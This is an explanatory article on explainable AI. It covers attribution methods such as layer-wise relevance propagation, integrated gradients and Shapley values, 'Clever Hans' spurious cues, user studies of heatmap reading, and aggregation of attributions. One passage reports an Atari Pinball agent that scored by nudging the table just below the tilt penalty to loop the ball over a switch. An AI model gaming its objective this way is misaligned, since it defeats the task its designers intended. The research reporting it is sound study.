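# From explaining single predictions to discovering how a model behaves in general

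## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the label "ship". In a neural network, the numbers that describe the input pass through layers of small computing elements called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple transformation and passes on the result. Training sets the weights, often millions of them, and nobody writes down what any one of them is for. Users can measure how often the model gets the label right, but this doesn't show how it arrives at the label, which is what the field of explainable AI tries to find out.

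A local explanation gives the reason a model produced one output for one input, such as why it rejected a loan application or labelled a photograph "ship". A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole class, dataset or range of inputs. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) reserve "global" for explanations of the entire model and call an explanation of a single class "semi-local". The broader definition above covers both.

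Many local explanations are attributions, which are sets of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one output. These parts, called input features, may be pixels, words or table columns. An attribution can also score internal units, such as neurons. A heatmap is a picture of the scores for an image, with strong colours where the scores are high.

A heatmap marks regions of an input, and a person has to work out what is in them. A concept, by contrast, is a property that a person can name or recognise across inputs, such as "stripes". Researchers represent a concept by a set of examples, an internal unit of the network, or a direction in the network's internal activity, such as a concept activation vector.

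A model can rely on spurious cues, which are input properties that go with the label in the data but have no real connection to the task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a car classifier trained on images where most cars are on highways. The model can score well by detecting highways, but it may then fail on a car in a field. The book puts faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, first among the properties of a good explanation. An explanation that points to a bird's beak is unfaithful if the beak added nothing to the score for "bird", even if the explanation looks sensible to a person.

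### Three ways to compute an attribution

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score $f(x)$ and divide it among the neurons of the layer below. They divide each neuron's share again in the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores $R_i$ add up to the output:

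$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

The basic rule shares out the relevance of a neuron $k$ in proportion to what each neuron $i$ below sent to it when the network made its prediction:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $k$. Suppose neuron $k$ has a relevance of 4 and received 6 from one neuron and 2 from another. Those two neurons get relevance scores of 3 and 1. If neuron $k$ had received 6 and −2 instead, their scores would be 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. Positive scores mark evidence for the label and negative scores mark evidence against it.

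The rule needs a fix when the sum in its denominator is close to zero. A common one is to add a small constant to the denominator, but the shares then no longer add up exactly. Scores that do add up can still mislead. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, and they construct a bad rule that satisfies them. For a simple one-layer classifier, it splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores add up exactly, but they all have the same sign as the output, so evidence against the label appears as evidence for it.

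Integrated gradients starts instead from the gradient of the output with respect to a feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Used directly as a score, the gradient fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example in which the output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero even though it alone produced the rise.

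Their remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, and to collect the gradients all along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to feature $i$ at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of that gradient over the whole line. In the one-feature example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output between the baseline and the input, and each score is the feature's share of that change. Sundararajan and colleagues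 report that the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them popular for machine learning under the name SHAP. The features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The calculation adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes at each arrival, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, this gives

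$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is therefore the average change in output, over all orderings, when $i$ is added to the features before it.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only one set of additive scores has three properties. The scores, together with a starting value, must add up to the output. An absent feature must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score must not fall. The theorem leaves the choice of $v$ open, and that choice causes much of the difficulty. Most models cannot take an input with a missing feature, so the analyst has to decide how to represent one.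 The analyst can fill the gap with values drawn from the whole dataset, or use only values that plausibly go with the features still present. The two methods agree only when the features are independent of each other. Exact calculation also needs $2^d$ combinations, which is generally impractical beyond about twenty features, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the example $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, with the baseline (0, 0). Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can change from 0 to 1. If $x_1$ changes first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, then rises to 1 when $x_2$ changes. The other order swaps the two contributions, so each feature averages ½. Integrated gradients uses the straight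 line from the baseline to the input, along which both features equal $\alpha$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is also $\alpha$, and the average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is ½. The same holds for $x_2$, so the two methods give the same attributions.

If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, only $x_2$ changes on the way to (1, 1), and integrated gradients gives the scores (0, 1). The model and the prediction are the same as before. Neither result is an error, because the even split explains the increase in output over an input where both features are 0, and the new scores explain the increase over an input where $x_1$ is already 1.

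The methods can also disagree when the baseline is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two features, at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). The first feature is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole output, giving (1, 0). Shapley values give ½ to each, because the output rises only once both features have been switched from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions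 and that a heatmap should come with a statement of the choices behind it. Such a statement is important when comparing thousands of heatmaps, since a change of baseline halfway through could be mistaken for a change in the model.

### Why a nonlinear model has no single list of important features

In a linear model the output is a weighted sum, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_jx_j$. Raising $x_j by one always adds $w_j$ to the output, whatever the values of the other features. Local explanations still differ from input to input. Lundberg and Lee show that, when the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. But these explanations all use the same weights. The weights are the global explanation, and anyone who has them and the feature averages can compute the local explanation for any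 input.

Even in a model as simple as $x_1x_2$, the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by one adds 5 to the output when $x_2$ is 5, adds nothing when $x_2$ is 0, and subtracts 5 when $x_2$ is −5, so no single number is the importance of $x_1$. An average over the data may be misleading. If $x_2$ averages zero, so does the effect of $x_1$, although $x_1$ matters for nearly every input.

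*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with measurements of iris flowers. Two models learn to separate one species from two others by sepal width and length. The linear model uses sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear model uses different combinations of width and length for different flowers.

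Their second illustration is a deep neural network that detects ships in photographs. The heatmaps for individual pictures show that the wheelhouse is a good indicator of a ship in some, while the sails or the bow matter more in others. Lapuschkin and colleagues also consider the average of these heatmaps, and its most prominent region is the centre of the image. The average correctly describes the collection as a whole, but sails and wheelhouses appear at different positions in different photographs, so averaging pixel by pixel blurs them together and shows only roughly where ships tend to be in the frame. A reader who saw only the average would not learn that the network uses sails.

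Local explanations are easier to get right because each covers only a small region of inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a simple linear model can imitate a network fairly well within such a region, but cannot do so faithfully over all inputs. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) formalizes a related point, that for a given limit on an explanation's complexity, local explanations have on average no more error than a global one. The complexity needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions for a global explanation, but for a local one it grows only logarithmically with the steepness of the model's output relative to the allowed error.

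### From one case to a general claim

Suppose the heatmap for one photograph has its highest scores on the sails. If the heatmap is faithful, the network used the sails in that photograph. To show that the network recognises ships by their sails in general, an analyst would need to count how many ship photographs show the same pattern and find the conditions under which it holds, since sails may matter only where the wheelhouse is out of view. The analyst would also need to show that the sails drive the output, for example by painting them out and checking whether the score for "ship" falls. A deliberate change like this, to an input or to the network's internal activity, is called an intervention.

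Some of the limits on what a single explanation can establish are mathematical. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who knows what type of function the model is, sees its prediction for one input, and receives an explanation of that prediction. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label other inputs. They prove that gradient explanations are not informative for differentiable functions in general. The intuition is that a sufficiently flexible function can have any given value and slope at one point and still fit almost any labels elsewhere. SHAP explanations are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that its gradients and curvature are low or that the tree is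 shallow.

The negative results extend to any finite number of explanations, so even many heatmaps don't by themselves establish what a model will do with the next input. These results apply to tabular data and to functions of unlimited complexity. A trained network may well be less complex, but its users seldom have the bounds to prove it. Counting can still show how common a pattern is. If a pattern appears in 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, it probably appears in about 30% of photographs from the same source. That estimate holds however complicated the model is, because it concerns only how often the pattern occurs, not whether it will occur in a particular photograph.

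Counting, however, does not show what drives the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association (A goes with B), the next is intervention (changing A changes B), and the highest is the counterfactual (for this very input, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, if a pattern of activity inside a language model predicts when it refuses requests, researchers may say that the activity is associated with refusal. If they change the activity and refusals change with it, they may say that it affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They still may not say that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for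 new kinds of prompt. Sarpong and Commey place most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, on the lowest rung.

An intervention can give convincing evidence of how a model produced one output without showing how often the model works that way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which are networks of internal units with weighted links showing how they contributed to one output. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph had an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated units for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step drove the answer to this prompt. But the graphs gave satisfying insight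 for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and a biased sample, and say they cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate in other cases.

An analyst gets from single explanations to a claim about a model in roughly this order. The analyst checks individual explanations for anything odd, pools the scores over a dataset, and groups similar attributions into strategies, which are recurring ways of reaching a prediction. Spectral relevance analysis does this grouping by clustering heatmaps. The analyst then names the concept that a group shares, asks how the model uses it across many inputs, and tests the answer with interventions.

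## Reading explanations one at a time: what people find and what they miss

The simplest way to look for unexpected behaviour is to compute explanations for some inputs and read through them for anything odd. Several well-known discoveries in explainable AI came from doing this. In later experiments, the method worked much less well when the reader did not know what to look for.

### Discoveries made by eye

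Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two image classifiers that both performed well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. In LRP heatmaps for the horse photographs, the network's highest scores were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were mostly in the lower left corner, on a source tag, a line of text giving the photograph's origin. The accuracy figures had not revealed this difference. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horses in this dataset. Nobody had noticed it before, since people rarely look through thousands of training images.

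The researchers then tested the idea by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

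Another of their cases was a neural network trained to play the Atari game Pinball, at which it outscored human players. Late in training, the heatmaps highlighted a few pixels around the high-scoring switches but not the flippers, which players normally use to keep the ball in play. This was odd, and the heatmaps didn't show what the network was doing instead, so the researchers watched it play. The network moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. The game penalizes players who tilt the table too far, but the network's nudges stayed below the limit. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after a few such movements.

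Heatmaps can also be reassuring. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall of bricks, heatmaps from successive stages of training gained high scores first on the paddle and later at the corners of the playing field. By then the network had learned to dig tunnels at the corners, an efficient strategy that human players also use.

In these cases, specialists read the heatmaps. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether other people could make a similar discovery. They used their own attribution method, LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. They deliberately trained a biased classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs,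 it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. They then saw the same images with LIME explanations:

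| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. Both mistakes revealed the cue, and nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. No comparison group looked at the images a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

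*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, found that heatmaps were enough for people to identify biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. One of its two hypotheses for why is that a heatmap shows where the model's evidence lies but not which features there the model uses. This matters little when the heatmap highlights a patch of snow, because the patch contains nothing else. But when it highlights a dog's head, the model may be using the ear shape, fur colour or coat texture.

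### How many explanations a person has to read

Suppose a cue occurs in a proportion $p$ of inputs and an analyst reads $n$ explanations of randomly chosen inputs. The probability that none of them contains the cue is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% probability of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The right-hand side is 13.4 for $p = 0.2$ and 298.1 for $p = 0.01$, so the analyst needs 14 and 299 explanations, respectively. For rare cues the number needed is close to $3/p$, or about 3,000 explanations for a cue that appears in one input per thousand.

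These figures assume that the viewer recognises the cue the first time it appears. If the viewer recognises it only half the time, the effective proportion is $p/2$. A viewer may also dismiss the first odd heatmap and take notice only at the second. The table gives the number of explanations needed for a 95% probability in each case.

| Inputs with the cue | Seen at least once | Seen at least twice | Recognised at least once, if the viewer recognises it half the time |
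|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 598 |

The result also depends on where the sample comes from. The source tag was on about 20% of horse photographs, so 14 heatmaps of horses would probably have included one. If horses made up 5% of the whole collection and the tag appeared only on them, it would be on 1% of all photographs, and someone sampling from the whole collection would need 299 heatmaps for a similar chance of seeing it. An analyst who reads explanations only for the model's mistakes could miss the tag, because it helped the classifier get horse photographs right.

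Lapuschkin and colleagues describe expert analysis of individual heatmaps as laborious and costly, and it can still miss problems. They inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories but missed a second artefact, in the padding around aeroplane images, which they found only by grouping the heatmaps automatically.

Choosing examples well can reduce how much people need to read. Ribeiro and colleagues developed a procedure to pick a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter in many predictions. They tested it with two classifiers that distinguished online posts about Christianity from those about atheism. The first had learned from the original posts, in which message headers and authors' names revealed the topic. The second had learned from posts with many of these features removed. The first was more accurate on test posts from the same source (94.0% against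 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of websites (57.3% against 69.0%).

The participants, 100 in each condition, were recruited online and had no expertise in machine learning. They saw explanations of six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each, and had to choose the classifier that would work better in the real world. They did this well in every condition, and clearly better when the procedure had picked the documents than when they were picked at random. The computer still has to explain a large pool of inputs before it can pick a few for a person to read. The experiment also used text, where a reader can recognise an author's name at once, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the question of how to pick images for future work.

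### Looking for a cue that nobody has described

In the wolf study, the researchers knew about the snow and chose examples that exposed it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered a harder case, in which an engineer has to check a model that a hospital is about to deploy. The model detects knee arthritis in X-rays by looking for a hospital tag, and the engineer does not know about the tag. They asked whether explanations could alert her to it.

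To find out, they trained models on three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of a single class. The cue was a small text tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, which is hard to see. For the hand X-rays, the affected class was "pre-puberty".

They then checked that each model had learned what they intended. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the affected class, and added the cue. The model's "spurious score" is the proportion of these images that it then assigned to the affected class. They counted a model as spurious if this score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

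Next they compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. They used it for three measures:

- The **known spurious signal detection measure** compares a spurious model's heatmap for an image with the cue to an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value means that the method can confirm a suspicion.
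- The **cause-for-concern measure** compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model for the same image without the cue. A high value means that the spurious model looks normal.
- The **false alarm measure** compares the heatmaps of a normal and a spurious model for the same image with the cue. A high value means that the normal model looks spurious.

Besides integrated gradients, the methods used on the hand X-rays were the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backward through the network.

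| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

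The heatmaps located the tag reasonably well when it was there. They largely failed to mark the blur in images that had it, and the known-signal values for blur were at most 0.35 on all three tasks.

The false alarm values show that a heatmap should not be trusted just because it highlights something suspicious. The heatmaps of normal models, which did not use the tag, still resembled those of spurious models. In a separate comparison with the ideal heatmap, which marks only the tag, the normal models' heatmaps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 across the three tasks. A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to run a test like the one with the Ferrari. Guided backpropagation had the highest values on all three measures for the tag, as one would expect of a method that produces similar heatmaps for different models. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods of this kind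 barely respond to changes in a network's upper layers.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own rule, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean only weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the spurious and normal models produced different heatmaps. A better argument for their conclusion is that the engineer has only one model, so she can't see how a normal model's heatmap would have differed. The heatmaps of two normal networks may also differ from each other.

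The researchers tested two other types of explanation and found that both also depended on the user's prior knowledge. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept chosen by the user, could detect the tag and the stripes when the user thought to test for them, but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the user tested only medical concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It ranked tagged training images highly when given a test image with a tag, but the user had to know to choose such an image.

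They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's predictions.

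| Median rating | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been told about possible cues and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious model. Those who saw explanations but had not been told about possible cues gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the explanations made them less enthusiastic about the model but did not lead them to conclude that it was defective.

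### Why inputs without the cue give no warning

A local explanation accounts for one output, so it has little to say about parts of the model that played no role in that output. A small invented example makes this precise. Let $s$ measure how much an image looks like a horse, and let $t$ be 1 if it has a tag and 0 if it does not. Compare a normal model with a spurious one:

$$f_{\text{normal}} = s, \qquad f_{\text{spurious}} = s + 10\max(0,\, t - 0.5)$$

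For an image without a tag, $t = 0$ and the second term is zero, so both models output $s$. The gradient with respect to $t$ is also zero in both, because a slight increase in $t$ does not reach the threshold of 0.5. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0 for both features, assigns $s$ to the horse and nothing to the tag in both models. The explanations are identical, so reading more of them for untagged images would not distinguish the models. For an image with a tag, the spurious model outputs $s + 5$, and integrated gradients assigns the extra 5 to the tag.

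The choice of baseline can change this. If an analyst calculates Shapley values by filling in missing features from a dataset where 20% of images have the tag, the tag contributes 1 on average. An image without the tag then gets a score of −1 for it in the spurious model, because the model's output is lower than it would be on average. A reader would still have to work out why a blank area of the picture had a negative score.

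Analysts can also look at the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to associate sheep with a coloured patch that the researchers had added to training images. The classifier mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. An ordinary heatmap of that photograph could not show the patch because it wasn't there. The researchers then found that the training images with the most influence on the prediction were pictures of sheep with the patch. Heatmaps of those images showed that the patch influenced the prediction more than the animal did. This avoids the problem that Adebayo and colleagues identified, at least in a constructed case where the missing patch had caused a visible mistake. An analyst would have had less reason to investigate a sheep that the model classified correctly.

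### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued, in reply to Adebayo and colleagues, that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and cannot be used to compare different types of explanation. To show this, they made some artificial heatmaps that marked exactly what a model used and others that were pure noise, with no information about the model. The known-signal measure was 1.000 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.965 for the noise.

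They instead tested whether a machine-learning classifier could classify an explanation as coming from a spurious or a normal model. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different random starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, using images not used in its training. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

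The researchers compared heatmaps from integrated gradients, lists of influential training images, and a method that predicts from a network's internal activity which concepts are in an image. They used two sets of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the three cues, first for all images and then for images without the cue from a class unconnected with it.

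| Type of explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unconnected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unconnected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Concept predictions | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

All the scores are above chance, and the heatmaps for 3dshapes identified spurious models almost perfectly. Even heatmaps of images that had nothing to do with the cue were enough to identify the spurious models. Cardozo and colleagues report that these heatmaps contain no obvious sign that a person could use. They suggest that learning a spurious cue may change how a network processes entirely unrelated classes. In the invented example above, by contrast, the two models process the horse identically.

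The result does not mean that an engineer could have found the hospital tag. The classifier learned from 140 models labelled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all used the same cue as the models in the test. The engineer has one unlabelled model and does not know the cue. The images were also much simpler than X-rays. Cardozo and colleagues did establish that the failures in the earlier study were not due to a lack of information in the explanations. Better tools for comparing explanations could therefore help, even if more careful reading would not.

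### What people take from a single explanation

Several user studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how people read explanations. Some people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the final choice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

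Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. This points to a more general problem, because participants spent only about 54% as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. A spurious cue often produces correct predictions, as the source tag did, and people are least inclined to study the explanations for those predictions.

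People can notice bias when the explanation names the relevant feature. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They were shown local explanations of a model that recommended whether to approve loans. In most versions of the study, the model was more likely to approve loans for men than for women. Participants saw seven decisions, including one in which a man and a woman with otherwise identical features received opposite recommendations.

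Comprehension scores averaged about 39 when the display stated the size and direction of each feature's effect, and 23 when readers had to infer them. Participants who understood the model better perceived more bias and trusted it less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers changed the display so that people perceived less bias, without making the model any fairer, and trust went up. The task was easier than finding an unknown cue, because sex was one of only five features and the questionnaire asked about discrimination directly.

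The results were worse when the display left out the evidence. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the US qualifying exam for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. Some also saw accuracy statistics, and others saw these along with charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

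Participants who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and they trusted it more than those who saw the least. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information noticed possible problems with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more. Only three participants partly identified what the model used, and nobody identified it fully. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed what the model used. The study therefore provides evidence about how irrelevant detail persuades people, but it doesn't test how well they read attributions.

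Even accurate attributions leave many readers unable to predict a model's behaviour. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people learn how a simulated AI classified graphs of values over time. Highlighting was meant to show the part of each graph that the AI had used, and it overlapped with the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new graphs. The 70% and 55% groups did worse than the 100% group, while the comparison between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive. Even in the 100% group, only some participants did much better than chance. Others predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, which is more worrying for anyone hoping to discover a cue by eye, because predicting well doesn't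 show that they have found the right one.

People's own sense of understanding is not a reliable check. In the same study, participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people felt they understood the AI better and trusted it more when text written by a language model was added to visual explanations. These changes in perception do not show that participants got better at predicting what the AI would do or at noticing its errors.

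Readers also draw conclusions that a local explanation cannot support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of the score for one applicant, "Alex". The first gave a Shapley value for each feature. The second, a counterfactual explanation, gave a small set of changes that would lead to a different outcome. The third showed curves of how Alex's score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed the same.

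The participants generally understood what each explanation showed directly. When a question went further, they seldom said that the explanation didn't contain the answer. Four of the nine took a negative Shapley value to mean that raising the feature would improve the score, although it describes only the contribution of the current value. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important for the original score. All nine applied the trends in Alex's curves to other applicants, but in a nonlinear model those trends may not hold for others.

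Showing people more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When participants saw all three side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite and treat the others as confirming it. A chatbot that answered questions by providing a suitable explanation didn't correct the earlier misreadings either. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a version that first tells users when and why the explanation they are looking at can't answer their question, then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this version made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that the original explanation did not support.

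## Adding up attributions over a dataset

Each column in a table of data means the same thing in every row, so an analyst can compute attributions for every row, collect them in a second table with one column per feature, and summarise each column. Shapley values suit this because every score is in the units of the model's output. A score of 2 represents the same shift in the prediction for age as for blood pressure. Summarising thousands of explanations always loses some information.

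### Four summaries of the same scores

If the two inputs of the earlier product model, $f = x_1x_2$, are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average output is 0. The expected output is still 0 when only one input is known, because the other is equally likely to be positive or negative. It therefore changes only when the second input becomes known, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature half the output.

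| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The signed mean of each column of scores is 0, so a reader could wrongly conclude that neither input matters. The signed mean is 0 for every feature of every model if the features are independent and the analyst fills in missing features from the same data that the average covers. Each score measures a departure from an average, and these departures cancel over the whole dataset. Signed means are more useful for parts of a dataset, for instance to compare the average score for income among women with that among men.

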